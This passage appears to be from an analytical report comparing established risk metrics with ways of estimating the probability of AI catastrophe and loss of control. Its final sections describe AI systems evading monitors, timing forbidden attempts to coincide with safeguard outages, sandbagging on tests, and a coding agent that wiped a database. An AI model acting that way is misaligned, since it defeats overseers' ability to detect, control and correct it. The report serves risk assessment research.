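Here x is the size of the bank's position, σ is the volatility of prices, R is the capital available to cover losses and k is a multiplier. If volatility rises and capital doesn't, the permitted position shrinks in proportion. Danielsson reports that the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40 in the Russian crisis of 1998. A bank that had been at its limit could then keep only 40% of its position. Many banks used similar models, so they sold at the same time and made the fall in prices worse.

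He concludes, as a corollary of Goodhart's law, that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". But his account of the 1987 stock market crash suggests that regulation is not necessary for such a breakdown. Many institutions were then using portfolio insurance, a hedging method that required them to trade futures as prices moved. They all tried to make the same trades at once, although no regulator had told them to. In both crises, institutions were using the same method.

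Individual traders can also work around a limit. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) considers traders who care little about extreme losses. A limit on the VaR or expected shortfall of their final results does not restrain them, because they can arrange to lose a great deal in a few very unlikely cases. The paper finds that the same limit can work if the bank applies it continuously while they trade. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends partly on how often the bank enforces it, which a supervisor can change.

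Engineers usually respond to a risk assessment by repairing the weak points it identifies, although the reactor's pumps and valves don't themselves react to it. Downer and Ramana (2020) point out in *Empires built on sand* that engineers use the same knowledge to design a reactor and to estimate its risk, so anything they have misunderstood can make the reactor more dangerous and the estimate too low. Weather forecasting is different, because meteorologists' ignorance of the weather in London ten weeks from now doesn't make rain more likely.

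### A shared way to disagree

In *Building a Boundary Object*, the sociologists Yuval Millo and Donald MacKenzie (2007) use the history of the Chicago options market to offer an explanation of why people kept using these numbers despite their many defects. They studied models for pricing options rather than VaR, but the models had a similar purpose. Three groups needed to measure the risk of a trader's portfolio. Traders worried about prices moving against them. The clearinghouse, which guaranteed the contracts, worried that traders would fail to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried about brokers' customers.

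In the 1970s the clearinghouse worked out each trader's deposit by splitting the portfolio into simple positions and adding up a fixed charge for each. A complicated portfolio could be split in many ways, and every night the clearinghouse had to search for the one with the lowest total charge. To save computing time, it sometimes ignored a strategy. Traders then complained about paying for risks they didn't have, and the exchange often had to mediate.

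By 1986 the clearinghouse had switched to a model that simulated price changes and set the deposit at the worst simulated loss. Leading trading firms already used similar models. Traders and the clearinghouse still disagreed about how risky a position was, but they could negotiate because they now agreed on how to measure the risk. Millo and MacKenzie call the model a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can all use even though it means something different to each.

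The models failed in October 1987, when some computers showed call options, which give the right to buy a share, priced higher than the share itself. The SEC still approved the clearinghouse's model, provisionally in 1994 and fully in 1997, although it had tested the model only in a calm period. A senior SEC official told the researchers that "the model is always wrong", because it would not provide the capital needed in times of stress.

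Millo and MacKenzie, in *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, attribute the success of such methods mainly to their usefulness for communication and organisation, and less to their accuracy. Their evidence doesn't show that accuracy was unimportant, though. The model was wrong about crashes, but in the SEC's tests it predicted gains and losses on ordinary days better than the old rules did. Millo and MacKenzie also warn that one case can't establish how other risk measures succeed. Clearinghouses still rely on models of this general type. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Rethinking Risk for the Portfolios CCPs Actually Clear* cites a 2023 count in which 20 of 49 European clearing services used some form of VaR. Kumanduri and Karimi (2026), in *Understanding Margin Model Performance*, describe the standard test, which is whether the deposits would have covered losses at least 99% of the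 time.

Without a shared method, experts disagreed widely about how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down. General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called the company's figure "nonsense", and the issue stayed unresolved for 15 years. Fault trees made it easier to find the source of such disagreements, because both sides could see which failures an analyst had included and whether he had treated them as independent. The method also helped the industry's critics. David Lochbaum could not have shown that two nearly identical plants had very different results if their owners had done different kinds of calculation.

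Climate scientists can likewise explain most changes in the carbon budget, because they publish its inputs separately. Someone who doubts the allowance for methane can replace it and recalculate the budget. In the JPMorgan case, Senate investigators could compare the old and new VaR for the same portfolio on the same day. The number was often wrong in all three fields, but outsiders could find out why.

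### Other rules behind the number

None of the three metrics had to prevent a catastrophe alone. The SEC could tolerate a model that failed in a crash partly because its capital rule was meant to protect customers from positions their broker had taken without their intending it, not from a market-wide collapse. The rule also required a minimum amount of capital, \$250,000 or a fixed share of the broker's debts, regardless of the model's results. At JPMorgan, a simpler limit on the loss from a 10% rise in the price of credit insurance finally stopped the trading.

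Reactor regulators relied on multiple layers of protection, known as defence in depth, long before they had a credible CDF. Hanauer wrote in the 1960s that probability analysis could not yet give adequate assurance that analysts had considered every way a reactor might fail. A second barrier helps even against a failure nobody has listed, provided the same cause doesn't destroy both. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that Britain gives numbers a smaller role than the United States does. British operators have to show that they have reduced risks as far as is economically and technically feasible, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

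The carbon budget has even less direct force. National laws and targets restrict emissions, so revising the budget by 40 Gt doesn't change what a steelworks may emit the next day. This makes errors in the budget less dangerous, but it also means the budget limits emissions only if governments act on it.

### False assurance

The opposing view is that a flawed number is worse than none, because people relax when they see it. In *Blame the models*, Danielsson (2008) complains that having a number for risk seems to matter more than having a correct one. Millo and MacKenzie observed much the same, but saw it as a reason for the models' success.

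VaR can be low even as the danger grows. Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, argues that measured risk and underlying risk tend to move in opposite directions. While a bubble inflates, prices rise steadily and measured risk is low, although the eventual fall is getting larger. However, *Quantitative Risk Management in Volatile Markets with an Expectile-Based Framework* (2025) cites a study of the 2007–2009 crisis which found that banks overstated VaR in calm periods and then had clusters of excess losses in volatile ones.

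In *What are risk models good for?*, Danielsson still sees a use for the models in comparing traders. If three traders deal in the same things and one trader's VaR suddenly jumps relative to the others', she may be taking too much risk, the others may be taking too little, or the model may be wrong. A manager should look into it in any case. But Danielsson thinks the same models can be dangerous as a guide to the stability of the whole financial system, because that depends on extreme events. The false-assurance objection is therefore much stronger against some uses of a number than against others.

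For reactors, Downer and Ramana argue that official assessments have led governments to treat catastrophic accidents as too unlikely to plan for. American emergency rules, for example, provide for evacuation and stocks of medicine after minor leaks but not after more serious ones. Experts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledge in private that the assessments are better for comparing designs than for stating an absolute risk. Yet the agency's 2004 guidelines told staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" when speaking to the public.

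This is good evidence that a number can mislead people, but officials were complacent before they had a credible one. In 1966, experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might breach the containment building. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1965 draft design rules had required the building to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The agency also moved money away from molten-core research, because its advisers thought that better cooling systems would make a meltdown implausible. Wellock notes that the agency had not yet adopted any numerical risk criteria.

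Officials commissioned the Reactor Safety Study expecting it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft put the probability at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher. The study's summary still gave false assurance, but its analysis corrected engineers' earlier underestimate. Whether a number creates false assurance depends partly on what people would have believed without it.

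It also depends on how far the number goes beyond experience. Wheatley and colleagues studied about 15,000 reactor-years with five core damage accidents, which is enough to show that a CDF of one in a million would have been far too low for the fleet as a whole. Westinghouse claimed one core melt in 2.4 million years for its AP1000 reactor. Four hundred such reactors would average one core melt every 6,000 years, so the claim depends on the models alone. When an expert challenged the computer models used for the building around the reactor, the NRC replied that it had no basis for rejecting the results without specific information that they were materially inaccurate. This put the burden of proof on the expert, even though nobody can check the number.

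People can't use a shared method to correct errors if only one body has the authority to apply it. Vermont wanted to close the ageing Vermont Yankee plant on safety grounds when its licence expired in 2012, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had renewed the licence for 20 years. The operator sued, and in 2013 an appeal court ruled that the NRC had sole authority over reactor safety and that the state could not overrule its conclusions. The operator later closed the plant for economic reasons.

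## Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe

The first candidate measure for AI is the median or mean of the probabilities that experts or forecasters give when asked how likely a catastrophe is. Unlike the three established metrics, it has no separate inputs for an outsider to check.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Newspapers quote the question about how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%, and the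 mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some people gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces both figures.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes them. The team wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher.

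The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance at 10% or more. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the version.

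The low response rate is a bigger problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. It could also understate their worry, because AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less, and some of those people give high estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts extinction at about even odds. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings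 have led people to underrate the surveys' methods.

The wording of a question can affect the estimates more than the choice of respondents does. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and AI Impacts says the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear.

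Questions about harm vary in the same way. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts put the probability that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median estimate for "extremely bad" alone was 2%.

### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to improve on questionnaires. In late 2022 it began a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections, tried to change each other's minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI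 by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though FRI paid them for persuading others.

FRI now also runs a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Recruiting more experts would make the average forecast steadier but would not reduce either source of variation.

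### MIT's study of 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

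Under business as usual, in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the average estimate was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures are alarming, but their threshold for catastrophe is much lower than extinction. Wheatley and colleagues assumed that a reactor accident would cost \$100 billion on average. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they rated the same risk, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

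The 18 probabilities don't combine into a total either, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
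| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in FRI's tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
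| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | Mean 50.5% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk about AI and extinction, which is probably much of the reason its figure was high. The organisers had also added a note about "unimpeded" AI development to the AI Impacts question.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the group it comes from. If the risk were 10% in every five-year period, the total risk by 2100 would be 79%. People also lose track of the period when they repeat an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which had only about four years left.

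The estimates also differ in the size of the event they cover. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, FRI asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the MIT study's threshold for a catastrophe.

### Loss of control and other harm

Most of these figures cover every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, including its use by terrorists or dictators. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, twice the median for AI in general. The two medians are inconsistent, since loss of control can't be more likely to cause this outcome than all causes together, but each respondent saw only one version of the question. Mentioning a specific way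 for things to go wrong may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The MIT study separates the risks better, though not completely. Its "dangerous capabilities" category includes harm from malicious people and from accidents as well as from AI systems with the wrong goals. The list also has separate items for AI systems that pursue their own goals and for the loss of human agency as people delegate decisions to AI. The second of these resembles the passive route in the Singapore definition of loss of control. Neither item is among the five that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, but all 24 were above 5%, so the experts must have put each of the two between 5% and 10% in that scenario. This range is probably the closest the study comes to an estimate of loss of control, but it is for a much smaller disaster than the AI Impacts question describes.

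In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can think extinction is fairly likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

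### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities like these are too unreliable to guide public policy. A forecaster could convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or by deriving the probability from a theory, but they think neither is possible for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from how often similar drivers have crashed, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these gives any information about whether people could lose control of a system more intelligent than they are.

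Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe hit Earth, although nobody has seen such an impact. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. There is no comparable relationship for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even a correct date wouldn't show whether people would stay in control.

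The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In FRI's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read on the published chart. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge that would make their guesses better than anyone else's.

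This is a strong argument against treating the numbers as measurements, but it doesn't show that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These biases seem real, but nobody knows how large they are.

Their argument from scoring rules is weaker. They say that an unsure forecaster should report a figure near the top of her range, because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. But under that rule, a forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. That looks high next to 0.1%, but it accurately summarizes what she believes.

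### Decisions and nearer questions

One reply is that governments can't avoid using a probability. Suppose that a safeguard costs \$100 billion and would halve the chance of extinction, and that extinction counts as a loss of \$550 trillion, the top of Stix and colleagues' scale. The safeguard is then worth buying if the probability of extinction without it is above about 0.04%. A government that refuses it is acting as if the probability were lower or the safeguard wouldn't work, even if no minister has considered either possibility.

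People who disagree about the probability can still agree about what to do. In this example, the \$100 billion safeguard is worth buying at either the AI experts' estimate of 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups would disagree about a safeguard costing \$5 trillion, which is worth buying only if the probability is above about 1.8%.

I think this reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable. Applying it also requires knowing the share of the risk that the safeguard would remove, which is at least as hard to find.

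The other reply is that forecasters can show their skill on questions that are settled sooner. FRI scores its panel's predictions as the outcomes become known, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions about AI with what happened that year. If people who expect a catastrophe consistently do better on such questions than people who don't, that is some reason to take their longer-range views seriously.

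A good forecasting record is not a strong reason to trust someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because skill may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that being good at predicting elections would not make a forecaster's prediction of an alien landing believable. They add that even a long record is little evidence of how well someone judges rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. She would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that the two would need to make about 100 million forecasts under one scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

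Those totals depend heavily on the assumption that the two people forecast different events, which makes the difference between them hard to distinguish from luck. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Nobody makes that many forecasts about AI, so the objection still applies, but it is weaker.

### Waiting for the outcome

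Suppose that one group of forecasters puts extinction at 5% by 2100 and another puts it at 0.4%. If the century ends safely, the first group had given that outcome a 95% chance and the second had given it 99.6%. The odds that the first group was right, relative to the second, change by this factor:

0.95 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 0.954

Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would lower their estimate of the chance that the first group is right from 50% to 48.8% after a century without an extinction. If the risk were the same in every century, it would take about 6,300 years without an extinction to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the first group. An extinction would multiply the odds in favour of the first group by 12.5, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

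Bank supervisors can settle a similar disagreement in a year. Suppose one model implies that a bank's losses will exceed the forecast on 1% of days, and another implies 5%. If losses exceed the forecast on two of the year's 250 trading days, the evidence favours the first model by about 1,100 to 1.

The MIT figures are easier to check than the extinction estimates, because they cover smaller disasters and only five years. If they are accurate, then on average at least 1.8 of the 18 risks should lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, counting an event twice if it belongs to two of them. If none did, that would be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. But people would first have to agree whether AI had caused, say, the decline of democratic norms. The forecasts also assume business as usual, so if governments added strong safeguards and no catastrophe followed, the experts could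 still have been right.

A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimists give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict AI. Those estimates would then be a poor argument against restrictions.

Forecasters can agree without being right. Because the outcomes were so far away, FRI's tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that in any repeat of the tournament, the published medians would be the obvious thing to predict. Something similar may already have happened with language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question, which probably echoes the published polls.

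### What the estimates can be used for

A probability is a good way to express concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, although "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Listeners learn from this that he thinks the danger is serious and not remote, which they would not learn from the word "concerned".

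Experts can also use probabilities to rank risks, though only roughly. In the MIT study, the four highest average severities were all between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The estimated probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. A government could use the results to choose a group of risks to work on first, but not to decide which one ranks highest.

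Setting a limit would be much harder. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, roughly 200 times the NRC's benchmark for core damage. But a plant owner can show the regulator which pumps and valves account for the plant's estimated core damage frequency and then improve them. An AI developer that exceeded a limit based on a survey could dispute the choice of experts, which would usually cost less than changing its systems.

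A change in the median estimate also would not show whether a policy had worked. If the median fell from 10% to 8% in the year after a new law, the law might have reduced the danger, but the fall might also reflect different respondents or better news that year. The MIT experts' lower figures with pragmatic mitigations are predictions of what safeguards would achieve, and nobody has yet compared them with actual results. The AI Impacts survey has also been far too slow to serve as a trigger for action, since 21 months passed between asking the questions and publishing the answers.

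Finally, a regime can't divide the probability among developers. Suppose four companies had to share a 10% limit. A panel could estimate the risk from each company's systems, but each estimate would depend on what the other three did. A company might release a model early only because a rival was about to release one. The experts gave this kind of competition a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030, and that probability couldn't be assigned to any single company.

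## Calculating a probability from the ways control could fail

When an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, others can't see how she reached the figure. A core damage frequency (CDF) is easier to challenge, because a critic can object to one step in the calculation and redo it. Some risk analysts want to calculate AI risk in the same way, by listing the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. For loss of control, this would be the closest thing to a CDF.

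### A workbook for AI risks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method reactor engineers use, into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors go through a long list of an AI system's features, including its abilities, specialist knowledge and the tools it can access. For each feature, they write down chains of events that could end in serious harm, working forwards from the feature and backwards from the harm, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees.

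They then estimate the likelihood of each step. In a simple case there are three:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

With made-up values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues think such a precise figure would be misleading for an event without precedent, so assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands instead. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. The wide bands make trends hard to see, because a scenario could go from a 12% chance to a 45% chance without leaving the highest band.

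The workbook's overall result also differs from a CDF because it is the level of the worst scenario, whereas reactor engineers add up the frequencies of all the paths to core damage. If a system had 100 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%, but the workbook would still show the level for 1 in 1,000. But adding up the workbook's scenarios would count some of them twice, because its categories deliberately overlap.

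Wisakanto and colleagues argue against a single total because it would hide the different ways risks affect society. They also report results for six kinds of harm, such as failing infrastructure and the breakdown of governance. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they chose to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to estimate real quantities, such as the probability that AI will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. In one of them, a criminal group steals and encrypts a small company's data and demands a ransom.

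Each of the nine models needs four estimates: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success comes from splitting the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, and that an attempt has five steps, each of which succeeds 55% of the time. All five succeed about 5% of the time. If a successful attack costs the victim \$2 million, the expected damage is:

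- 20 × 10 × 0.05 × \$2 million = \$20 million a year

If AI gave moderate help at each step, raising the step's success rate to 70%, about 17% of attempts would succeed and the expected damage would more than triple, to about \$67 million.

To estimate how much AI helps attackers, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with the help of an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could do. The answers form a curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can read its risk off the curve without asking the experts again.

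The experts also give a range for each estimate. A computer then picks values from the ranges many times and calculates the damage each time, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose each of the four estimates in the example has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the simulated damage figures would fall between about \$2 million and \$180 million. If an expert who is too high on one estimate is too high by the same factor on the rest, the range widens to between \$250,000 and \$1.6 billion. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

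In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the total risk, and systems that could do every benchmark task would increase it further. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

They also used language models to simulate experts, because a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who are hard to find. The simulated experts' estimates of total damage were lower than the human experts' estimates, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Using this shortcut for loss of control would mean relying on AI systems to estimate how likely AI systems are to escape control.

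Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert had to check. He objected to all three, which shows that one reviewer could spot planted errors, but not that the nine unchanged figures were right. Comparing the models' predictions with later events is a better test. For example, one model predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

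### Estimates for loss of control

A similar worked estimate for loss of control is hard to find. Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyber attacks, but they believe it would also work for loss of control, which they argue has the same basic structure, with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. It therefore seems that the method does not cover much of the passive route to loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI.

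The method also starts from the level of risk without AI. For cyber attacks, analysts can draw on historical data, because criminals were stealing data long before language models existed, and ask experts only how AI changes the figures. Loss of control has no such baseline, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, so experts would have to supply almost all of the figures.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement. Its framework uses 29 sets of tests to score AI models on three factors: whether a model pursues goals that people didn't intend, whether it has the skills to do serious harm, and whether it can do so unnoticed. It then multiplies the three scores, on the theory that loss of control requires all three at once.

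To check the result, they ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in contained environments and counted a failure whenever a model achieved a harmful goal without a monitoring system detecting it. The models' overall scores correlated with their failure rates at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and its score on the third factor accounts for the difference.

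This is encouraging, but 13 models are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that assumes the models are unrelated, when five are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was only 0.57. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario around one element from each of their three factors, so they have shown that the score predicts the kind of failure it describes, but real losses of control may be of a different kind.

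The score isn't a probability either. A model that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as likely to escape control, and the score doesn't refer to any period of time. Converting it into a frequency would require knowing how often the simulated conditions occur in real use.

### Missing paths and failure rates

Reactor analysts have been adding to their lists of possible accidents for 50 years, and the lists are still incomplete. Analysts of AI loss of control have no agreed list to start from, and most of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected were too vague for anyone to estimate their cost.

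Analysts can add a term for everything they have left out, which Murray and colleagues call a leak. They set it to zero in their cyber models for simplicity, while acknowledging that they haven't included every path. Leaving it at zero is tolerable for ransomware, where the common methods are well known. If the listed paths to loss of control added up to 1 in 10,000 and the unlisted ones to 1 in 1,000, a published figure without the leak would cover about a tenth of the risk.

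Reactor engineers can start from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system doesn't divide into parts like these. Researchers have made some progress in understanding neural networks' inner workings, but they have no failure rates for a model's honesty and judgement that they could combine in the same way.

The safeguards around an AI system are more promising, because they consist partly of ordinary software and people, whose failures a company can record. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends research into how often the most promising strategies for keeping control would succeed. Such estimates could fill in part of the calculation.

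Analysts would also have to revise their figures with every model release. Ten years of records for a valve are a good guide to the next year because the valve stays the same, but AI models change quickly. In 2025 alone, the share of Cybench tasks that Anthropic's models could solve rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The benchmark curves are meant to account for such changes, but once models can do nearly every task, analysts need a harder benchmark and new estimates from the experts.

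### Attempts that coincide with gaps

Unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, an AI system pursuing its own goals might wait for a safeguard to fail before acting. The simplest version of the CDF formula would then give the wrong answer, because it treats failures as independent.

Suppose that an AI system makes ten attempts a year to do something its operators have forbidden, and that the safeguards are down 0.1% of the time. If the attempts come at random times, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the system makes every attempt while the safeguards are down, there are ten failures a year, even though the number of attempts and the reliability of the safeguards are the same.

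Even a small amount of good timing makes a large difference:

| Share of attempts timed to coincide with a gap | Failures per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 |
| All | 10 |

An analyst who assumes random timing is therefore right to within a factor of two only if at most one attempt in 1,000 is well timed, and establishing that would take a very long record.

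The extra failures come from the covariance that Wortman and colleagues found missing from the simple CDF formula. Unlike a storm hitting a plant, an AI system that acts strategically can look for any weakness, including one the analysts haven't noticed.

A system that waits until the safeguards are down can also make the record look better as the danger grows. Suppose the safeguards are down once a year for just under nine hours, or 0.1% of the time, and the system makes its only attempt then. Attempts fall from ten a year to one, which a regulator who counted attempts would report as a 90% improvement, but failures rise from 0.01 a year to one.

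All this assumes that the system has a lasting goal and some way of knowing when the safeguards are down. Many failures involve neither. The coding agent that wiped a company's database didn't time its action to a lapse in the safeguards, and it is reasonable to assume that mistakes like that happen at random times. The ordinary method may therefore work fairly well for the mild events that Stix and colleagues call Deviations, and much less well for the worst cases.

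A strategic system might also deliberately perform badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that this would make every risk model too optimistic, because all of them rely on test results. They expect the probability that tests understate a system's abilities to matter more than any other input.

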